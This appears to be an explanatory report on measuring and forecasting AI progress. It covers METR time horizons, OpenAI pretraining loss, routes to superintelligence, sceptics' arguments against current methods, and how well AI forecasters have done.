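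Every version of the claim has a problem with its unit of measurement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. If the degrees on a thermometer got narrower towards the top, a room that warmed steadily would seem to warm faster and faster. The ECI could have the same fault, and then part of the "twice as fast" result would come from the scale. METR had other internal data to compare the index with, which reduces the worry for METR but not for readers who can't see the data.

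Finally, the scores come from well-specified tasks at one company. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work whose success is slow to confirm, and METR's tests of judgement showed models still lagging. If choosing directions remains a job for people, it will increasingly limit the pace of research. If it takes 10% of researchers' time, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI makes the other 90% infinitely fast. The same arithmetic limits how much AI can shorten drug development.

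Anthropic could settle some of this with a controlled experiment, randomly assigning research projects to teams with and without its newest models and having people score the results without knowing which teams had them. Competition makes this hard to justify, since half the teams would have to work without their best tool for weeks. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic by a useful amount, perhaps a third or more than half, but there is no direct evidence yet that the speed-up compounds.

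### How METR measures time horizons

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, is easier to picture than the ECI. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming and research, and then has models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long each task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of five hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people five hours, not that it works for five hours. An employer would rarely accept a 50% failure rate.

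METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November, Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks and reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. The horizon grows a little over threefold in a year at the first rate and tenfold at the second.

This doesn't prove that AI research recently sped up, because the January data already gave a doubling time of 2.9 months for models since 2024. The two figures come from different task sets, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign of a new acceleration in 2026. The drop from a seven-month doubling time came earlier, around the time of the first reasoning models.

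Small changes in the tasks can also change the result a lot. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same.

Long tasks cause most of the uncertainty. The January set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the rest. If those estimates are double the true times, a strong model's measured horizon will also be about double what it should be, a difference equal to 3.6 months of progress at the current pace. There are also few attempts to average over, so a model that solves six out of ten very long tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

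For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, an increase that would take models over seven months at the November pace. Better timing would help, but to time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, and those tasks might be too easy for the best models within a year.

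### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published a measure that doesn't need human timings. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI's abilities come mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. To calculate it, researchers take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that came next, reverse the sign, and average the results over many fragments. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

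overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, which are usual here, these correspond to giving the correct next fragment a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, would predict a slowdown.

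But progress was uneven during the slow period. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and its loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's. That drop accounts for roughly the whole decline in METR's slow trend from 2022 to early 2026. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, pretraining at OpenAI barely improved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier.

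gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the sudden fall was mostly a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that broke the standstill as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply all of that research and its unused computing power within months. This explains the timing without any help from AI researchers, and it predicts that the fall will slow when the backlog runs out.

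Pachocki's forecast fits gw's account fairly well. He wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI had already been responsible for most of the 2026 improvement, he would be very unlikely to describe those advances as still to come.

The data have other weaknesses. OpenAI measured the loss on a fairly small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments, which can alter the loss by itself. If the sample includes code that recent models helped to write, newer models may predict it better for that reason alone.

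Even a perfect measure of loss would miss much of what makes models useful. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. The long standstill at OpenAI supports this, since its models improved enormously during those years. Ivanov tried to measure the improvement that loss misses in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models that anyone can download. Among those with equal loss, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of open-weight models. By that estimate, about half of recent progress would have happened without better pretraining.

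The reverse can also happen. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the ECI nor METR's similar index shows the sharp break seen in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model that predicts text better may therefore not score much better on benchmarks until its developers also train it to use long chains of reasoning well.

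Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from a model at 0.76 to one in the middle of that range would take about five months at the 2026 pace and more than three years at the old pace. But nobody knows which abilities would appear there. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about the chart that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

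### From AGI to superintelligence

At the Stargate launch, Son expected that superintelligence would follow AGI, and Genewein and colleagues examine how that might happen. By their standard, a superintelligence must be more capable than large organisations of people, not just the best individual. They describe four routes to it, which could all be under way at once.

The first path is scaling. Developers could train larger AGI systems, run them for longer on each problem, and run more of them. The second is a new paradigm, in which somebody finds a better method than today's neural networks and training. In the third, many AGI systems work together and become superintelligent as a group, even if no single member is. The fourth is recursive improvement, which could speed up the others, for instance by finding the new paradigm sooner.

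Scaling is the easiest to quantify. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on computing power grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these increase effective computing power about elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold. At that rate, effective computing power would be ten billion times as large after ten years. For every AI system that can run today, there could then be more than one for each person on Earth.

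Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for a decade, because it would end up about 9,500 times as high as today. Starting from the $540 billion that Javorsky expected companies to spend in 2026, it would reach around $5,000 trillion a year, more than 40 times the size of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by also working out what happens if only the hardware and algorithms keep improving. The cost of running a given AI system would then fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. Even if models never got any smarter, almost anyone could afford what only the largest companies can do now.

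But more computing power may not bring proportionally more intelligence. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the one before, exponential growth in computing power gives only steady progress in ability. Developers may also run short of good training data, although models can generate some of their own by practising in simulations. More advanced models might need so much computing power that they stay expensive to run even as computing gets cheaper. Any tasks that still need people would limit the speed of the work that depends on them.

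Copies of one AGI model are likely to make the same mistakes, so a million of them checking each other's work may miss an error that a few people with different training would notice. Human organisations get much of their strength from employing people who know different things. Developers could train the copies differently, but then they would have to pay to train each kind.

On recursive improvement, Genewein and colleagues note that growth which feeds on itself usually runs into a limit, giving an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where AI research would level off. Progress might stop just above human ability, leaving AGI and little more, or continue far enough that superintelligence could arrive within a few years of AGI. They conclude that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", a much weaker claim than Son's. They also warn that even a system far beyond AGI would not be omnipotent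 and might be unable to cure ageing or restore the planet's climate.

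## The case that present methods will not reach AGI

AI can take over AI research only if it can eventually do all of it, and many researchers doubt that today's kind of system ever will. The best-known evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, which asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. According to Brookings, a think tank, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

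AAAI (2025) published the results that March, in a report by 24 experienced researchers. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in company research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could skip topics, and only slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. If a similar share answered the one on AGI, the 76% comes from about 260 people, though news reports usually apply it to all 475. Respondents also volunteered, so they may not be typical of AI researchers.

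The wording gives no date and doesn't define scaling or current approaches. Some respondents may have been thinking only of larger models trained on more text, and others of reasoning models, which OpenAI had introduced the previous September. Somebody who expected AGI from larger models plus one new idea would have answered "unlikely", as would somebody who thought AGI impossible.

Journalists overstated the result. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* called the present approach a "dead end". Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that most members thought neural networks alone would not be enough. That claim is closer to the answers to a separate question about symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, as a proof checker does. About 62% of those who answered that question thought symbolic techniques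 would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

All the respondents answered by March 2025, four months before language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also answered before AI disproved the unit distance conjecture in 2026 and before it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Some would probably answer differently now. Others could say that these results came from reinforcement learning on checkable problems, not from scaling alone.

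### Three claims about the limits of AI

Doubts about present methods range from a claim that most developers would accept to one that would rule out nearly everything they do.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models alone will not reach AGI | OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but later training made its models far more capable | Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026 |
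| Language models with reinforcement learning and tools will not reach AGI | Mistakes on easy questions, weak vision, poor judgement, no lasting learning on the job | Results in research mathematics, rising scores on messy office work |
| No neural network will reach AGI | Arguments from principle | Networks already do things that such arguments seemed to rule out |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made the mildest claim in early 2025, when he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He has since left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs, and now calls language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). But the systems he wants to build instead are also neural networks, so his view does not support the third claim.

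Edward Chang of Stanford argues in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026) that language models are necessary for AGI but not sufficient. He thinks they need a separate layer that keeps track of earlier commitments, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, and determines when to stop. It is unclear whether this is an argument against present methods, because companies already run their models with software that does some of this. If that software counts as a tool, Chang is describing an extension of present methods.

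The second claim matters most for investors and governments, because the companies are building language models with reinforcement learning and tools. Four technical arguments bear on it.

### Learning from few examples

Each training example changes a network's numbers only slightly, so a network trained from scratch needs many examples. AI100 (2021), a long-running Stanford study of AI, noted that deep learning often needs tens of thousands of examples or even millions, which some fields cannot supply. Surgeons had performed only a few hundred heart-lung transplants worldwide, for instance. Language models need far more data. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion fragments of text, roughly 100,000 times as much.

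Explicit rules can reduce the need for data. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who trained at MIT, uses a neural network to recognise objects in a picture and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Scientific American that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, while her system needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, her system reaches 92%.

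Chang replies that people don't start from nothing either. A four-year-old may learn to identify cats from three or four labelled photos, but only after four years of looking at the world. A trained language model also has a lot to build on, and can pick up a rule from its instructions without any change to its weights. Chang gave models two sums in which the minus sign meant plus: 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7. When he then asked for 8 − 3, every leading model he tested answered 11.

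This works best when the new rule combines familiar things. Chang also found that even ten examples might not be enough for rarely seen animals. The argument from few examples is therefore strongest for tasks unlike anything in the training data, and weak for most office work, which resembles millions of documents in that data.

### Learning on the job

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model may therefore repeat a mistake that a user corrected the day before, unless software saves the correction and adds it to the model's input. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the AAAI panel listed this inability to learn from corrections among the basic shortcomings of present systems, along with poor long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory for events.

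Developers can't easily fix this by letting a model train on every conversation, because new training can overwrite old knowledge. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it lost the ability to add one.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models' inability to learn from experience is a reason to abandon them. Yet defenders of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods using more computing power keep beating systems that people have built their own knowledge into.

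The usual reply is that a model can keep notes. Some models can read a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words. A full record of an employee who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day would fill that space in less than two months, but good notes take up much less room. Notes work well for facts, such as how a client likes reports laid out, but badly for skills that people can't put into words, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiments will fail.

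Developers can also train a new version on what the last one got wrong, which improves every copy at once in a way no human workforce can match. So the lack of learning on the job will probably slow AI down most in work that depends on long local experience. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because most benchmarks measure how a model performs on its first day in a job, not after a year.

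### Models of the physical world

LeCun's main argument is about what models learn to predict. A language model chooses the next fragment of text from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000, so it can give each one a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model that has to predict each pixel will waste capacity on how individual leaves move, or produce a blurry average of the possibilities.

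LeCun's alternative, JEPA, learns to predict a compressed description of the scene. Ideally, the description omits details such as leaves but keeps a car that is about to turn. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reports that in a September 2026 lecture at a computer vision conference, he dismissed predicting pixels as the wrong problem.

He gave his favourite evidence in Seoul the following month, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a job without training. He accepts that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, and says this is because both involve predictable sequences.

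The comparison understates the teenager's experience, which includes 16 years of seeing and moving around. Many American states also require about 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's taxis already carry passengers without a driver in several American cities, though only in areas the company has chosen. But they use a lot of specialised equipment and training, so they are poor evidence that a language model could learn to drive.

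LeCun's method has shown some promise. In June 2025 Meta reported that V-JEPA 2, a model from his group, had learned from over a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot data. It could then guide a robot arm to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. That rate is impressive for so little robot data, but too low for most paid work. LeCun also has a company to promote, as do the people he criticises.

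How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Google DeepMind's definition covers only cognitive tasks, so a system could qualify without being able to drive or clear a table, though it would still have to understand what it sees.

### Reliability on easy questions

A system that can prove a famous theorem may still miscount coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

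On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. They also solved every family of questions at least once, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants, the five models' average fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and one weaker model outside the top five scored only 18.6%.

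Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More time to reason helped much less with these errors than with questions about text or symbols, probably because a model that has misread a picture bases its reasoning on the mistake. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on skills such as counting, reading text in images and tracking objects, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks people find easy. This supports LeCun's view that models have learned language much better than they have learned to see.

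The 86% is lower than models would score on a random selection of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd. Scores on a random selection might still be too low for a system that works unsupervised.

LeCun argued in 2023 that language models could never be reliable over long answers. If each fragment has a probability *e* of being a fatal mistake, an answer of *n* fragments is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 fragments would be correct less than 1% of the time.

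The formula is correct if no mistake can be repaired. But reasoning models often detect their errors and backtrack, and in mathematics a proof checker can reject the errors they miss. LeCun's argument still applies to mistakes that neither the model nor a checker can detect, which is often the case when a model misreads a picture.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming because both fields already have precise abstractions, such as formal logic. In other fields, they say, researchers should first build explicit maps of concepts and then use them to train small, specialised models.

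If Belova and colleagues are right, paying experts to grade work in fields with few formal rules won't help models much in those fields. It should help if models have succeeded in mathematics because their answers can be checked automatically. The rising scores on freelance projects and on Epoch AI's own tasks count somewhat against Belova and colleagues' view, although models remain much weaker on that work than in mathematics.

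### An argument against every neural network

Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, makes a far more sweeping claim, that AGI cannot come from current kinds of neural network "regardless of scale". In outline, the argument is:

1. Intelligence requires a system that can reorganise its own structure.
2. Neural networks are "static function approximators", which turn inputs into outputs in a fixed way.
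3. A larger network is only a larger function of the same kind.
4. So no amount of scaling will produce intelligence.

The second premise is true of the numbers inside a released model but misleading about what the model can do. Chang's models treated minus as plus after two examples, although the numbers inside the models stayed the same. A model can also write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. If it works as an agent, it can write a new program, run it, and change its plan when the program fails.

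A computer's processor also has fixed wiring, yet with enough memory it can run programs nobody had thought of when it was made. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that something similar holds for transformers, the type of network behind language models. If a transformer can write out enough intermediate steps, it can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently. Being fixed therefore doesn't prevent a transformer from solving these problems, though the proof doesn't show that training will find the right numbers.

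Bui also draws on John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment. A person who speaks no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese messages so well that people outside the room think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that following the rules is not understanding. Even if he was right, the person still gives good answers, and most companies define AGI by the work a system can do, whether or not it understands anything.

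The only part of Bui's argument that holds up is that today's models have practical difficulty learning on the job. This is a real weakness, but researchers can work on it, and nothing in the argument shows that they must fail.

Supporters of symbolic AI have a better case, because many successful systems already combine it with neural networks. Stockfish, the best chess program, pairs a neural network with a symbolic search through possible moves. Gary Marcus has argued for such combinations for years, including in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*.

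Mathematics provides evidence both for and against the view that AGI needs symbolic techniques. The models that won Olympiad gold did not use formal languages, but the most important proofs of 2026 came with versions in Lean, whose checker is a symbolic program. If a network that uses Lean counts as partly symbolic, the AAAI respondents may be right that AGI needs symbolic techniques, but developers won't have to change direction to include them.

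### Predictions that progress would stop

In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. He thought even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In March 2022 Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and GPT-4 the following spring.

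François Chollet helped launch the ARC Prize in June 2024 with an announcement that progress towards AGI had stalled. Each puzzle in the prize shows a few examples of a change to a grid of coloured squares, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. Language models were solving fewer than 10% of the puzzles at the time, but OpenAI's o3 solved 76% that December.

Reports in late 2024 that larger models were bringing smaller gains proved partly right, because OpenAI's pretraining stalled for a long time. But the company's models kept improving through reinforcement learning.

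The weaknesses that sceptics named have persisted, but their predictions have held up less well. Marcus complained in 2022 that deep learning was unreliable, and it still is. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from existing tests so that a reliable model should score 100%, and found that leading models still failed some elementary word problems. By late 2026 such failures had become rarer and mostly involved pictures. Models still need far more text than a child does and don't learn lasting skills from their users.

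Sceptics have often been right about a flaw but wrong to think that it would stop progress. Developers found ways around the flaw, or it mattered less than expected. This should make people cautious about the next prediction that progress will stop, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will overcome the next flaw. Four or five failed predictions are a small sample, and people remember the famous ones.

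### What should change a sceptic's mind

A sceptic who thinks that language models with reinforcement learning and tools will not reach AGI could name results in advance that would prove the doubt wrong. For example:

| Doubt | A result that should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | A model learns a newly invented language from the same short textbook as human students, and translates as well as they do |
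| Learning on the job | A model does one job for six months without a new release and improves as much as a new employee |
| The physical world | A robot run by a language model tidies kitchens it has never seen, after an hour of instruction |
| Reliability | A model is consistently right on 99.9% of new, randomly chosen easy questions, including questions about pictures |

The method matters as well as the result. If one of LeCun's JEPA systems tidied the kitchens and language models still couldn't, AGI would be closer, but LeCun would have been right about language models. If scores in mathematics and programming keep rising for another two or three years without much progress on any of these four, the sceptics' case will be considerably stronger.

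## How forecasters test a promise, and how well they have done

A promise is easier to judge once forecasters turn it into a question with a definite answer and estimate the probability of each outcome. They do this for elections, wars and, increasingly, AI. They could do the same for Amodei's promise that cancer will be a relic of the past by 2036.

### Writing the question

Forecasters begin with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether an event has happened. For cancer, they could ask:

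*Will the age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States in 2036 be at least 90% lower than in 2024, according to figures that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes by the end of 2038?*

The question is about deaths because a cancer that people live with for decades, as many now live with HIV, would arguably be a relic too. It adjusts for age because cancer mostly affects old people, so total deaths can rise in an ageing country even while the risk falls at every age. The two extra years give the agency time to publish. A 90% fall is a lenient reading of "relic", since the American rate of roughly 140 deaths a year per 100,000 people would only have to fall to 14. The question doesn't mention AI, so the answer would be yes even if deaths fell for some other reason.

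Loose wording can make a forecast hard to judge. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, gave a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI could write a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. But as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several people told her that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She decided that AI had met the forecast in spirit. The answer would have been clear if she had asked for a new theorem with a computer-checked proof.

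### Finding the base rate

Forecasters next check how often similar things have happened before. The American cancer death rate has recently fallen by about 2% a year, and at that pace it would fall by 22% between 2024 and 2036. To fall by 90% in those 12 years, it would have to drop by 17.5% every year.

Death rates have occasionally fallen that fast. American deaths from AIDS dropped by about 70% between 1995 and 1998, after doctors began combining several drugs. But a single virus causes AIDS, while cancer is hundreds of diseases. The American death rate from stomach cancer has fallen by more than 90%, but that took most of a century, and refrigerators and better food probably did more than medicine.

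No large country appears ever to have halved its overall cancer death rate in a decade, let alone cut it by 90%. It could still happen. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of an event at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of times it has happened in *n* opportunities. Counting the seven decades since the 1950s as seven opportunities gives 1/9, or 11%. Counting each decade separately in 30 rich countries gives 210 opportunities and a chance of 1/212, or about 0.5%. The first figure is high mainly because the rule starts from even odds. The second treats the countries as independent, although they all use much the same drugs. The base rate is therefore low, but its exact value is unknown.

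Amodei's defenders would object that no past decade had powerful AI. That is a good reason to move away from the base rate, but it is unclear how far.

### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters often split a claim into steps and estimate the chance of each one, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. The probabilities below are made up to illustrate the method.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed | Chance of getting this far |
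|---|---|---|
| Researchers find treatments that could prevent 90% of cancer deaths | 0.7 | 70% |
| The treatments pass their trials in time | 0.5 | 35% |
| Regulators approve them and nearly all patients get them | 0.5 | 17.5% |
| The death rate is down 90% in 2036 | 0.3 | about 5% |

No single step looks hopeless, but the chance that all of them happen is about one in 20. People tend to find a detailed story convincing when each part is plausible, and multiplying the probabilities of the parts corrects for that.

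The method can also make a forecast far too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver wrote that even a 50% chance at each stage would give Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the later ones should go up.

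The same applies to cancer. Suppose AI has an even chance of becoming extremely good at medicine. If it does, each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those averages gives about 6%. The chance that all four succeed is actually about 33%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. The table avoids this mistake only if the forecaster imagines that the earlier steps have succeeded before estimating each number.

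Forecasters can also overlook other routes to the same result. Deaths could fall without any new treatment if blood tests caught tumours early enough for ordinary surgery. If that had an independent 3% chance of cutting deaths by 90%, the total probability would rise from 5% to about 8%. A forecaster can also lower the estimate just by adding steps, since ten steps with a 90% chance each have a combined chance of only 35%.

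Splitting the claim also lets people check the early steps long before 2036. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that people can see whose forecasts to trust. For cancer, a forecaster could ask how many drugs will cut deaths by at least half in a late-stage trial by the end of 2028. If none did, the promise would be much less likely to come true.

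### Scoring forecasts

Once a question has an answer, the Brier score measures how far off each forecast was. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 1, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true probability is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first part comes from chance, and the forecaster can't change it. The second part is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster who sounds bolder or more cautious than the evidence warrants gets a worse average score.

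Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly done well on such scores. Most of them finished in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives an average Brier score of 0.146 for their combined forecasts, compared with 0.195 for those of ordinary forecasters. (Some tournaments use a version of the score that is twice as large, so figures from different tournaments may not be comparable.)

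### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, tested superforecasters on AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the design. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They worked first alone, then in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed groups, revising their forecasts as they went. The institute paid prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

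By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened, and the resulting Brier scores if each is treated as a yes-or-no question. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

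| AI result | Superforecasters | Score | Domain experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |

The experts and the superforecasters would both have done better by answering 50% to every question. The experts did less badly, but perhaps very few of them answered. On the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive, Hadshar counts only five to nine AI experts, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters.

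One surprise is weak evidence against a forecaster, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. The four results together are probably worth little more than one or two independent questions, because all of them came from the rapid improvement of language models. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but doing so repeats Silver's mistake of treating related events as independent.

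The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that here too, both experts and superforecasters underestimated the scores. AI researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but superforecasters' were still too low. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated.

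Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured, and experts expected 60 times as much. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They may have done better on AI because they were more optimistic about technology in general, not because they knew more about AI.

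Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, which suit simple rules. Metaculus separately analyzed all its AI forecasts and found that its users clearly beat naive guesses.

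### What people who follow AI expected

People who follow AI closely have done better at forecasting benchmark results, at least over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom worked in AI or had studied it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The forecast was also almost exact for a set of machine learning problems. It was too low for computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and cybersecurity (62% and 82%), and too high for a programming benchmark (88% and 80.9%).

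They did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains some of the gap. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Cotra came third in the survey. She overestimated nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that this is the reverse of what people usually say about AI forecasts.

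In 2026 Cotra erred in the other direction and forecast too little progress. The best model METR had tested by January had a 50% time horizon of just under five hours. Extending the trend gave a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised that to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

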